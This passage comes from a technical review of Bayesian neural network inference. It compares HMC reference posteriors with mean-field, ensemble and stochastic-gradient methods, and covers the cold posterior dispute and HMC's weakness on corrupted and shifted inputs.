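The cubic task seems to have a poor prior. With 50 hidden units and unit variance on every weight, the prior standard deviation of the function is about 21 at $x=4$, where the true value is 6.4. A next step would be to reduce the variance of the output weights and run HMC again. If HMC's error bars in the gap then shrank to a sensible width, the excess width would be a model limit.

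Their reference posterior has a weakness, since they checked convergence with plots and autocorrelations of individual weights and had no second reference to compare it with. The direction of the mean-field error in the gap is still credible because it agrees with Theorem 1.

### Recent comparisons

These steps affect how to interpret Sheinkman and Wade's finding that variational inference gave better uncertainty than HMC. They fitted networks to 500 noisy points from the curve $\sin(10x)x^2$, first varying the width from 20 to 2,000 hidden units, then the depth from one to six layers of 20 units. They ran HMC using NUTS, with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 to 4,000 samples. HMC usually predicted more accurately with one hidden layer, but its intervals for the function were too narrow, and they covered almost none of the true function outside the training range.

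Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored the posterior poorly. Ten HMC runs from random starting points gave very similar predictions for the 20-unit network, so either all ten failed in the same way or the posterior is that narrow. Sheinkman and Wade report coverage and prediction error but no $\widehat{R}$. For the network with 2,000 units, the infinite-width solution could have helped settle the question.

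The prior on the noise is another possible cause. It is half-normal with scale 0.001, whereas the noise in the data has scale 0.25. If both figures are standard deviations, as the notation for the weights suggests, the prior strongly favours noise that is far too small. By a rough calculation, the noise estimated from 500 observations would be near 0.07, and the function's error bars under exact inference would be about a third of their proper width. That would be a model limit, so HMC would reproduce it. Repeating the runs with the noise fixed at 0.25 would test this.

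The classification test by Haußmann and colleagues used points in two interlocking crescents, with no data in a square in the middle. The networks had three layers of 32 units, and the ensembles had ten members. Over ten random seeds, the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.063 for a single network, 0.060 for an ensemble, 0.049 for mean-field inference and 0.047 for HMC. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.032 for both mean-field inference and HMC. The standard deviations were 0.007 to 0.010, so these results do not separate mean-field inference from HMC.

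Their uncertainty maps do differ. Unlike HMC, mean-field inference treated the uncertainty in the missing square largely as noise, as if the classes overlapped there. Someone deciding where to collect more data would make different choices depending on which map they used. Haußmann and colleagues caution that the scores may not be similar for posteriors with well-separated peaks or strong correlations.

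Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested a network with two hidden layers of 10 tanh units, again with 20 data points and a gap. They ran ten HMC chains of 10,000 samples each. Compared with HMC, variational inference overestimated uncertainty near the data and underestimated it in the gap and beyond the data. Foong and colleagues found the same pattern with ReLU units.

In their network with two sine units, the variational standard deviations of the six parameters were 6 to 16 times larger than HMC's. For a Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field fit never has a larger standard deviation than the exact posterior. With 20 nearly noiseless observations, each peak of the posterior should be close to Gaussian, so unfinished training or a difference in the noise settings is a more likely cause than the independence assumption.

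### Faster samplers

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, train several networks normally and start one sampling chain from each. Each chain takes a fixed 60,000 steps and uses 120,000 gradient computations, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS in their scaling tests. With two hidden layers of 16 units, the sampler achieved a higher held-out log density than NUTS on all six regression datasets. Sampling time fell from 48 to 5 minutes on the *bikesharing* data and from 153 to 20 minutes on the *protein* data, but the sampler was no faster on the smallest dataset. NUTS was usually close to its limit of 1,024 gradient computations per sample, so the speed-up depends partly on that setting.

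The sampler is faster because it omits the acceptance test, but this is a drawback for a reference posterior because the samples do not follow the posterior exactly, even in an infinitely long run. Sommer and colleagues argue that with a well-chosen step size, this error is smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. Omitting the test is reasonable in a large network, but a small problem needs little enough compute to include it.

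Pooling the chains can also give the posterior's peaks the wrong weights. Each chain contributes the same number of samples, so if the chains stay near their starting points, a peak's weight depends on how often training finds it rather than on its posterior probability. Two peaks with probabilities of 90% and 10% would get equal weight if training found them equally often.

Thiagarajan and colleagues reduce the computation differently. They run variational inference first, fix the weights that contribute little to the predictive variance, and sample the rest with HMC. In the 141-parameter tanh network, this left 79 weights to sample, and the results were much closer to those of full HMC than variational inference's were. In a network with 172,401 parameters, it left 28,214, but full HMC required too much computation to run for comparison. The hybrid's average prediction error there was 7.5%,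 compared with 3.8% for variational inference alone. Because the fixed weights come from the variational approximation, the hybrid can't serve as an independent reference for it.

Much of the other recent evidence for sampling consists of held-out scores. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, sampling outperformed mean-field inference, Laplace approximations and ensembles on networks with about 700 parameters. These results are a good reason to use sampling for prediction, but as the cubic example shows, held-out scores don't measure closeness to the exact posterior.

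### From small networks to large ones

If a method clearly fails on a small problem, it cannot be trusted to reproduce the posterior in general. Success on a small problem is weaker evidence, because some errors grow with the size of the model. Odgers et al. and Coker et al. both found mean-field errors of this kind, which a small test would have missed.

However, failures on a small problem do not necessarily grow on a larger one. A second hidden layer removes the limit in Theorem 1, and a gap that is obvious with one input may hardly matter with a thousand. Conclusions are safest when a proof also covers the larger network, as Theorem 1 does for any number of units in a single hidden layer.

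Sommer and Rügamer think the field relies too much on toy models with tens of parameters, and they recommend testing on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, where flexible inference is still feasible. In one of their examples, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, sampling had an average log density of −0.26 on held-out images, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble. But they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size. Such a test can show which method predicts better, but if two methods disagree, it may be unclear which is closer to the posterior.

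Repeating the small comparison at several widths, depths and dataset sizes makes better use of an accurate reference. If the variance ratio in the gap stays near 0.1 as the network grows from 50 to 500 units, the failure probably isn't specific to the smallest network. If the ratio moves steadily towards 1, the original result should not be extended to larger networks. The reference needs checking again at each size because its errors may also grow. A few groups have run HMC on full-size networks, which takes far more compute.

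## Near-exact posteriors of image and text networks, and the cold posterior dispute

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used HMC to build reference posteriors for two networks of practical size. The first was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of ten kinds of object, and the second was a CNN-LSTM, a text network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. This let them measure how far methods that use less computation are from near-exact inference on the same network. Their results are also relevant to a dispute about why Bayesian networks often predict better when the posterior is sharper than the one given by Bayes' rule.

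### HMC on a full-size network

HMC needs a gradient over the whole training set at every leapfrog step. Izmailov and colleagues split this computation across 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that each chip held exactly 80. They used no data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch. With either technique, the network would not have had an ordinary likelihood.

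They chose the length of each path from the prior. On a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, an HMC path oscillates with period $2\pi\alpha$, and after a quarter of a period the position no longer depends on the starting point. So they set

$$L\epsilon=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, this gives about 70,000 steps per sample. The rule makes sense only if the posterior has roughly the same scale as the prior, and for most individual weights it did. The data left most weights, taken singly, about as uncertain as before training. A network can still learn a lot in this way if the data constrain combinations of weights, as in the wide linear network described earlier, whose slope came entirely from small correlations.

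Each CIFAR-10 sample took about an hour. Three chains started from different random weights, and each contributed 240 samples after the first 50 were discarded. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks and 800 for mean-field inference. For the text network, each sample took about 25,000 steps, and each of the three chains contributed 400 samples.

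Izmailov and colleagues tried the method on a small regression problem with gaps between the clusters of data, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Two chains gave almost identical predictions, with error bars that were narrow at the data and wide away from it. This extends the earlier HMC results on in-between uncertainty to a network with about 20,000 weights, but they tested only one dataset, and its true function came from the network's prior.

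### How far the cheaper methods are from HMC

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, including how often each method's top class agrees with the HMC reference's and its total variation distance from that reference. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it indicates how precise the reference is. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples by taking noisy steps on small batches of data without an acceptance test. Stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum.

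| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
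| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Mean-field inference was further from HMC than any other method except the single network. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beats SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC on total variation, but in their figures it is slightly behind both. Equally accurate methods can also make different predictions, as the sampler with a cyclical step size matched HMC's accuracy but favoured a different class on about 7% of the images.

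Calibration was even less informative about closeness to the reference. HMC was underconfident on the test images, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Mean-field inference and the ensemble were more confident than HMC, which brought their confidence closer to the true accuracy and made them the best calibrated of the methods compared. SGLD and the preconditioned sampler came closer to HMC's calibration curve. Choosing a method by its calibration would therefore have meant picking one of the two that differed more noticeably from HMC.

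HMC, SGLD and mean-field inference used the same network, images and prior variance, so the differences between them come from inference. The experiment cannot determine whether mean-field inference differs from HMC because of the variational family or because of how it was trained. Izmailov and colleagues started the means at the weights of an already trained network and ran 300 more passes over the data, and a different start or a longer run might have ended closer to HMC. The ensemble is not quite comparable with the other methods, because they tuned its weight decay separately and chose a value that appears to correspond to a prior variance of 1/10.

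### Is this reference near exact?

The evidence that the chains converged is good for predictions but poor for weights. $\widehat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues use a version of $\widehat{R}$ based on variances, so their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 in the formula given earlier, looser than the recommended 1.01. $\widehat{R}$ was also small for most weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of the weight space.

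Single chains seemed to explore widely. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to lie in three separate peaks. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. But the distance of 0.074 between chains is not negligible. If independent samples split evenly between two classes, each with full confidence, one chain of 240 samples would differ from a pool of 480 by only about 0.03 on average. Most test images are less ambiguous than that, so their sampling noise would be smaller. Sampling noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole distance, and either the samples are strongly correlated or the chains cover somewhat different functions.

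A more serious objection is that the chains may agree on predictions and still misrepresent the posterior, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Far more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so an exact sampler should spend most of its time in the large regions that produce simple functions. If the chains spent too much time in small regions, they would over-represent functions that generalise badly. On this view, the large $\widehat{R}$ values for some weights show that the sampler missed much of the posterior, which caused HMC's poor results on corrupted images (see the next section).

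I don't think the evidence supports this conclusion, though it can't be ruled out.

Swapping hidden units is enough to produce large $\widehat{R}$ values for weights, even when the chains represent the same functions. Each chain may still stay in its own part of the space, so that the starting points determine which regions the samples cover. If a chain moved freely between regions, the acceptance test would guarantee that it visited them in the right proportions over a long run. Poor accuracy on corrupted images does not prove that the sampling failed, because exact inference is the best predictor on average only if the data follow the assumed prior and likelihood, and corrupted images do not. On ordinary test images, HMC was 6 points more accurate than a single network.

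Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior might lie in regions their sampler cannot find. Their samples are good enough to show that mean-field predictions are clearly further from HMC's than the predictions of HMC's chains are from one another, but they are less suitable for ranking methods whose distances from HMC differ by 0.005.

### Temperature

The dispute over cold posteriors began a year earlier with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020). A posterior at temperature $T$ has the ordinary posterior density raised to the power $1/T$. At $T=0.1$, every observation counts ten times, and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its original variance. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. The cold posterior effect is the finding that predictions on held-out data are best at some $T<1$.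 With a correct model and exact inference, $T=1$ would be best on average, so a consistent effect means that the prior or likelihood is wrong or the inference is inexact.

Practitioners had been cooling their posteriors for years. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used stochastic-gradient samplers at low temperatures, and in one, a programming mistake caused the cooling. Papers on variational inference often tempered only the likelihood, at temperatures between 1/2 and 1/100,000.

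### The case against the prior

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB at a range of temperatures. At $T=1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log score improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even $T=0.0001$ was better than $T=1$. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

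They then looked for errors in the sampler, a form of stochastic-gradient HMC. In an accurate simulation, the momentum follows a known distribution, and the product of the weights and the gradient has a known average. The sampler passed both checks when they adjusted the step size for each layer and varied it in cycles. But a chain that samples a single peak correctly and never leaves it would also pass, so these checks are weak evidence that the sampler explored the whole posterior.

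Their comparison with HMC used networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units, and 100 training points generated from a network drawn from the prior. The two samplers agreed closely and predicted best at $T=1$. An undated online commentary that shares the paper's title, *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?*, questions whether this result holds for realistic networks and data. It also suggests cooling the prior and the likelihood separately, because changing a single temperature affects both and we can't tell which one matters.

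Wenzel and colleagues judged the sampler accurate enough and then examined the prior, a standard normal distribution on every weight. Each network drawn from this prior assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is a strange assumption for an image classifier. Changing the prior variance or scaling it to the size of each layer did not remove the effect. Larger networks needed lower temperatures, which Wenzel and colleagues took as another sign that something was wrong with the model.

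A strange prior can still lead to a good posterior if the data easily outweigh it. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC results depended little on the prior. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. On both datasets, every prior variance they tested gave better results than ordinary training. Individual HMC samples were often confidently wrong about an image, but they made different mistakes, so their average was much less overconfident.

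### The case against data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and cropped versions of the CIFAR-10 images. The network therefore sees many variants of each image, but the formula for the posterior counts each image once. Izmailov and colleagues argue that this may justify a lower temperature, because the augmented images contain more information than the formula allows for. To test whether augmentation was responsible, they reran the original code with and without it, and with two kinds of normalisation:

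| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about 4 points with augmentation and lowered it by 2 to 3 points without it, and the log scores changed in the same directions. This is the clearest experiment in the dispute, because switching off augmentation reversed the effect while the sampler and the prior stayed the same. It also weakens the earlier evidence against the prior, because Wenzel and colleagues generally used augmentation in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Even if augmentation had caused the whole effect, cooling would still have helped after they changed the prior variance.

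Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T=0.0193$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, with standard errors of about 0.15 points, and the log scores were practically equal. They call the result "slightly inconclusive" but still read it as a cold posterior effect, whereas Izmailov and colleagues take it to show that performance at $T=1$ is near-optimal. The two groups' accuracies at $T=1$ without augmentation differ by nearly 3 points, far more than the 0.7-point gap between the two temperatures, so details of the set-up matter.

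Wenzel and colleagues used no data augmentation with their text network, so it was the stronger evidence that augmentation doesn't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues challenge this result. Using the original code with its default settings, they obtained 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with the 81% first reported. They also ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log score, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. But the HMC runs used a prior variance of 1/40 or 1/50 (the paper gives both), while Wenzel and colleagues had used 1. Since both the sampler and the prior changed, we can't tell from the HMC result which change removed the effect.

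The problem with data augmentation lies in the likelihood, so a better likelihood could in principle fix it. But Cheng and colleagues report that Nabarro and others found the cold posterior effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.

### The case against the variational approximation

Mohan and Scaife (2023), in *MCMC to address model misspecification in Deep Learning classification of Radio Galaxies*, attribute the cold posterior effect to the approximation. They trained a network with 232,444 parameters to sort radio galaxies into two types, using 584 training images and no augmentation. They found no cold posterior effect with HMC, although variational inference with independent Gaussians had shown a strong one on the same task.

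| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.3% |
| MC dropout | 3.9% |
| HMC | 6.7% |
| Variational, Laplace prior, $T=0.01$ | 10.6% |
| Variational, Gaussian prior, $T=0.01$ | 13.0% |

Mohan and Scaife call the cause "model misspecification", but they mean that the Gaussian family fits the posterior badly, which is an approximation limit in this report's terms.

Their HMC reference is much weaker than the one for CIFAR-10. It had two chains, and some weights had $\widehat{R}$ values above 1. Each path was 50 steps of size 0.0001, about 30 times shorter than Izmailov and colleagues' rule would give for the same prior. Mohan and Scaife kept only every thousandth sample, which helps with the slow random walk that such short paths cause within a region but does little to move a chain between regions. The stated prior widths also differ, at 0.1 for HMC and 0.01 for the Gaussian variational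 run. If 0.01 is a variance, the priors are the same, but if it is a standard deviation, the comparison changed the model as well as the inference.

The test set had only 104 galaxies, of which HMC misclassified 7 and the ordinary network 3 or 4. As the temperature falls, HMC should approach a MAP estimate. Since a good single network made fewer errors than HMC did at $T=1$, one would expect cooling to help HMC too. The ordinary network may have been better regularised, or the HMC chains may not have converged. The study makes it plausible that the approximation contributes to the cold posterior effect, but it is too small to exclude other causes.

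Odgers and colleagues provide a much cleaner case, in linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood, where the exact posterior needs no cooling. A cold mean-field approximation keeps the exact mean and multiplies every variance by $T$. In the earlier example where all the inputs pointed in one direction, the mean-field predictions match the exact ones at a temperature of about 0.5 with two features and 0.011 with 1,024. At $T=1$, the mean-field predictions with 1,024 features were far worse than the MAP estimate's. This resembles the original finding that Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones.

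### Labels, noise and underfitting

According to other explanations, the likelihood is wrong even without augmentation. One, associated with Laurence Aitchison, is based on how people build datasets. Suppose that three annotators label each image independently, and the curators keep it only if all three agree. If each annotator says "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, the image enters the dataset as a cat with probability $0.8^3=0.512$ and as a dog with probability $0.2^3=0.008$. The correct likelihood of a label is therefore the usual one cubed, which is the same as tempering the likelihood at $T=1/3$.

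Wenzel and colleagues had considered a likelihood of this form, with an extra outcome to absorb the missing probability, but rejected it because the extra outcome could never occur. In a curated dataset, however, that outcome represents the discarded images. But three annotators would justify only mild cooling, and a temperature of 0.01 would require a hundred annotators who all agreed.

A related explanation is that standard likelihoods assume too much noise in the labels. Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that in regression, tempering a Gaussian likelihood at $T$ gives the exact posterior for a noise variance of $T\sigma^2$. If the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true value is 0.1, then $T=0.1$ corrects the model. The usual likelihood for classification has no noise setting to correct, so practitioners may be using temperature in its place.

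A third proposed explanation is underfitting. Zhang and others argued in 2024 that cooling corrects underconfident predictions, and Odgers and colleagues agree. But underfitting doesn't identify the cause, because a prior that is too strong, a likelihood with too much noise and a mean-field approximation with inflated variance at the data can all produce it. Odgers and colleagues recommend tempering only the likelihood if the model is at fault. If the aim is to bring a mean-field approximation closer to the exact posterior, they prefer to cool the prior as well, because tempering the likelihood alone would shift the mean.

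### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found a cold posterior effect in Q-learning, where an agent learns to predict the future reward of each action. They used no augmentation. Lower temperatures gave better results on four small video games, including the one on which they had tuned the method at $T=1$. A collection of MAP estimates even did better than posterior samples on a task designed to reward exploration, where one would expect genuine uncertainty to help most.

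They suspect both the prior and the likelihood. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace prior, which fits such weights better, improved performance. The prediction errors followed neither the Gaussian distribution that the likelihood assumed nor the logistic distribution that others had proposed. These are faults in the model, but better performance under a new prior doesn't prove that the old prior caused the cold posterior effect. To show that, the best temperature would also have to move towards 1 under the new prior. The case for ruling out the sampler as the cause also rests partly on earlier checks that Wenzel and colleagues made on other tasks.

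The most recent evidence, from Cheng and colleagues in November 2026, points towards inference as a cause of the cold posterior effect. They lowered the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ on three image datasets without augmentation. Two mean-field methods showed a pronounced effect and had the weakest overall results even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Temperature hardly affected methods that train several networks and push their weights apart, and it slightly affected versions that push the networks' predictions apart. Methods with the same network, data and prior still differed in this way, so the inference method must be responsible for much of the variation.

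The experiment did not include an HMC run, however, so it doesn't show which method was closest to the exact posterior. A weak response to temperature doesn't prove accuracy, because a few networks that have all settled near peaks of the posterior will look much the same at any temperature. Cheng and colleagues suspect that something like this happened when the repulsion acted only on the weights.

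These studies changed different things, so they support different attributions:

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | Sampler, data | Temperature, prior variance | Unclear, since augmentation was on |
| Izmailov and colleagues, rerun | Sampler, prior | Augmentation, normalisation, temperature | Augmentation |
| Mohan and Scaife | Network, data | Inference, temperature, perhaps prior | Approximation, tentatively |
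| Odgers and colleagues | Correct linear model | Inference, temperature | Approximation |
| van der Vaart and colleagues | Tuned settings | Temperature | Unclear, with known faults in the model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Network, data | Inference, prior family, temperature | Approximation, for much of the effect |

The findings are compatible, because a cold posterior effect can have more than one sufficient cause. Augmentation produced it in the original image experiment, and mean-field inference can produce it in a correct model. It is still uncertain how much of the effect would survive exact inference on a large network without augmentation. Running HMC at several temperatures on CIFAR-10 would test this directly but would require an extremely large amount of computation. In the IMDB runs, Izmailov and colleagues had to cut the step size from $10^{-5}$ at $T=1$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ at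 $T=0.03$, so a path of the same length took about 33 times as many steps.

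## Corrupted and shifted inputs, where exact inference does worse

HMC was at least as accurate as every method that used less compute on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but it was among the worst on corrupted copies of those images. Izmailov and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five intensities. The training data contained no corrupted images. For the corrupted images, the table gives average accuracy, the drop from accuracy on the clean images, and the total variation distance from HMC.

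| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | Drop from clean | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.8% | 10.5 | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 78.2% | 11.2 | 0.203 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 77.0% | 11.5 | 0.220 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 76.4% | 13.2 | 0.194 |
| Mean-field | 75.4% | 11.1 | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 73.4% | 14.0 | 0.205 |
| Single network | 71.0% | 12.4 | 0.334 |
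| HMC | 70.9% | 18.7 | 0.133 |

HMC's accuracy fell more than any other method's, to the same level as a single network's. Under the strongest pixelation, HMC reached 44% accuracy and the MAP estimate 69%, although the images were still recognisable.

The HMC reference is also less precise on corrupted images, where one chain agreed with the other two on 86% of images, compared with 94% of the clean ones. But HMC's average accuracy varied by only about a point between runs, so chance cannot explain its 6-point shortfall against the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted images may be a sign of a poor approximation. Their figures support this only loosely. The sampler closest to HMC was less accurate than SGLD, as they suggest, but plain stochastic-gradient HMC was both slightly closer to HMC and nearly 5 points more accurate than the preconditioned version.

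### Weights that the data never constrain

The best explanation so far comes from Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the inputs change between training and use, while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black (value zero) in every training image.

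Suppose that input $k$ is always zero in training. Its weight $w_k$ into a hidden unit then always multiplies zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of all the other weights $\theta_{\text{rest}}$, the posterior is

$$p(w_k,\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal{D}) = p(\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal{D})\,p(w_k).$$

The posterior of $w_k$ is therefore exactly its prior. If the prior has mean zero and variance $v$, and the input takes the value $c$ in use, the weight adds a random term $w_kc$ to the unit's input, with variance

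$$\mathrm{Var}[w_k c] = v\,c^2.$$

The MAP estimate sets $w_k$ to zero, where the prior density is highest, so the input adds nothing. With $v=0.01$, one input at $c=3$ adds a variance of 0.09, but 100 such inputs add 9, a standard deviation of 3.

In a linear model, these random terms would average to zero, so they would increase the uncertainty without changing the mean prediction. In a network, the nonlinear hidden units cause the mean to change too. For example, a ReLU whose input is −2 on the clean image outputs 0, but if the random terms give that input a standard deviation of 3 around −2, its average output is 0.45. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also prove that, in ReLU networks whose other weights are bounded, once $c$ is large enough, the class that a sampled network predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image, provided those random weights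 clearly favour one class.

This is a model limit, because the formula describes the exact posterior. Under the prior, a corner pixel is no less likely to matter than a central one, and the training images contain no evidence against this. A better sampler would still draw $w_k$ from the same prior, which weakens the objection that HMC did badly on corrupted images only because its chains had missed much of the posterior.

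### Linear dependence and image patches

Inputs that are always zero are rare outside datasets like MNIST, but the argument extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose that every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$, with the constants scaled so that all their squares, including $c_0^2$, sum to 1. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $v$, the combination

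$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$$

keeps its prior distribution, where $b$ is the unit's bias. The MAP estimate sets this combination to zero.

For example, suppose two pixels are equal in every training image. The data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. If the pixels differ by $d$ in a corrupted image, the unit's input gains a random term $(w_1-w_2)d/2$, with variance $vd^2/2$. The MAP estimate makes the two weights equal, so this term is zero.

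A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image, so a dependence between pixels matters only if it holds in every patch, and a black corner is not enough on its own. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so some combinations of pixels within a patch hardly vary. Noise makes these combinations vary, but moving a digit across the image leaves the patches much the same.

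The same thing can happen without any corruption if the training set is very small. Fifty MNIST images vary along at most 49 directions in a 784-dimensional pixel space. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits, and MAP reached 66.4%. With 1,000, both reached about 90%.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation with principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Along the low-variance components of MNIST, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. This held for a fully connected network and, using patches, for a convolutional one. The theory covers only directions with no variation at all, but in these experiments nearly constant directions behaved the same way.

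They then added noise to the test images along either the 50 highest-variance or the 50 lowest-variance components. HMC and MAP were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components. Noise along the low-variance components reduced HMC's accuracy but hardly changed MAP's. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the noise affected only those directions.

The mechanism explains failures on noisy images better than failures on blurred ones, where the ResNet sampled with HMC was also weak. Blur smooths an image, so it should reduce variation along the fine-detail directions rather than add to it. Pixelation creates both flat blocks and sharp edges, so its net effect is hard to predict. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did not trace the ResNet's weak results on these images to particular directions, so unconstrained weights may be only part of the cause.

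### How widespread the failure is

Their main experiments used two networks smaller than the ResNet. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For each network, they ran one HMC chain, kept 90 samples, and compared the results with a MAP estimate and an ensemble of ten networks. On the fully connected network, going from 100 to 1,200 samples changed accuracy by at most about 3 points across six corruptions, so a shortage of samples was not the problem.

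On MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, the convolutional ensemble consistently beat HMC. With a Laplace prior, HMC did no better than guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. HMC was most competitive on digits that had been moved, rotated, rescaled or sheared, as the theory predicts. When the convolutional networks classified photographs of house numbers instead of handwritten digits, HMC's accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than that of both MAP and the ensemble.

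On CIFAR-10, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on clean images but worse than a single MAP network on all four kinds of noise. On STL-10, a separate collection of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's classes, HMC did better than MAP but much worse than the ensemble.

Low accuracy would be less serious if HMC's probabilities reflected how unreliable its predictions were. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its log-likelihood and calibration were better than MAP's on average, so the extra uncertainty had some value. But they were much worse than the ensemble's at high corruption intensities, and on the strongest impulse noise and pixelation HMC was worse than MAP on both measures. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a model with good uncertainty should still have some idea what a slightly altered, easily recognised image shows, rather than simply flag it as unfamiliar.

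### Why some approximations suffer less

Mean-field inference has the same problem as exact inference when an input is always zero in training. The data do not constrain the weight on that input, so the best mean-field distribution for it is also the prior. Mean-field inference's advantage comes from other linear dependencies among the inputs, where the exact posterior has correlations that a mean-field distribution cannot represent.

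The two equal pixels show how this works. Give both weights a prior variance of 1, and suppose the data add 99 to every entry of their precision matrix:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}100&99\\99&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The exact posterior variance of $w_1-w_2$ is 2, the same as under the prior. The mean-field variance of each weight is $1/\Lambda_{jj}=0.01$, so the variance of the difference is 0.02. If corruption makes the pixels differ, the mean-field network's output gains a hundredth as much variance as it would under exact inference. The mean-field approximation underestimates the posterior variance, but this error offsets a fault in the prior. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could match the exact posterior in this direction, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues expect it to be as fragile as HMC.

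They compared mean-field inference with HMC and MAP on the fully connected MNIST network:

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

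Under Gaussian noise, mean-field inference falls between the other two, which fits the theory because MNIST has both black corners and subtler dependencies. Because MAP ignores the unconstrained directions, the theory does not explain why mean-field inference beats it on brightened and striped digits.

Deep ensembles are robust because they average MAP solutions, each of which ignores those directions. MC dropout and SWAG also stay close to a MAP solution. This robustness depends on the initial weights as well as the prior. Networks trained without a weight penalty were about as robust, because their weights started near zero and training left the unused ones unchanged. Larger random initial weights made the results worse on most corruptions.

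SGLD doesn't fit this account so easily. Over a long run, its noisy steps should spread the unused weights about as widely as the prior does. Yet it was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C, and neither study explains why.

### Changing the prior and keeping HMC

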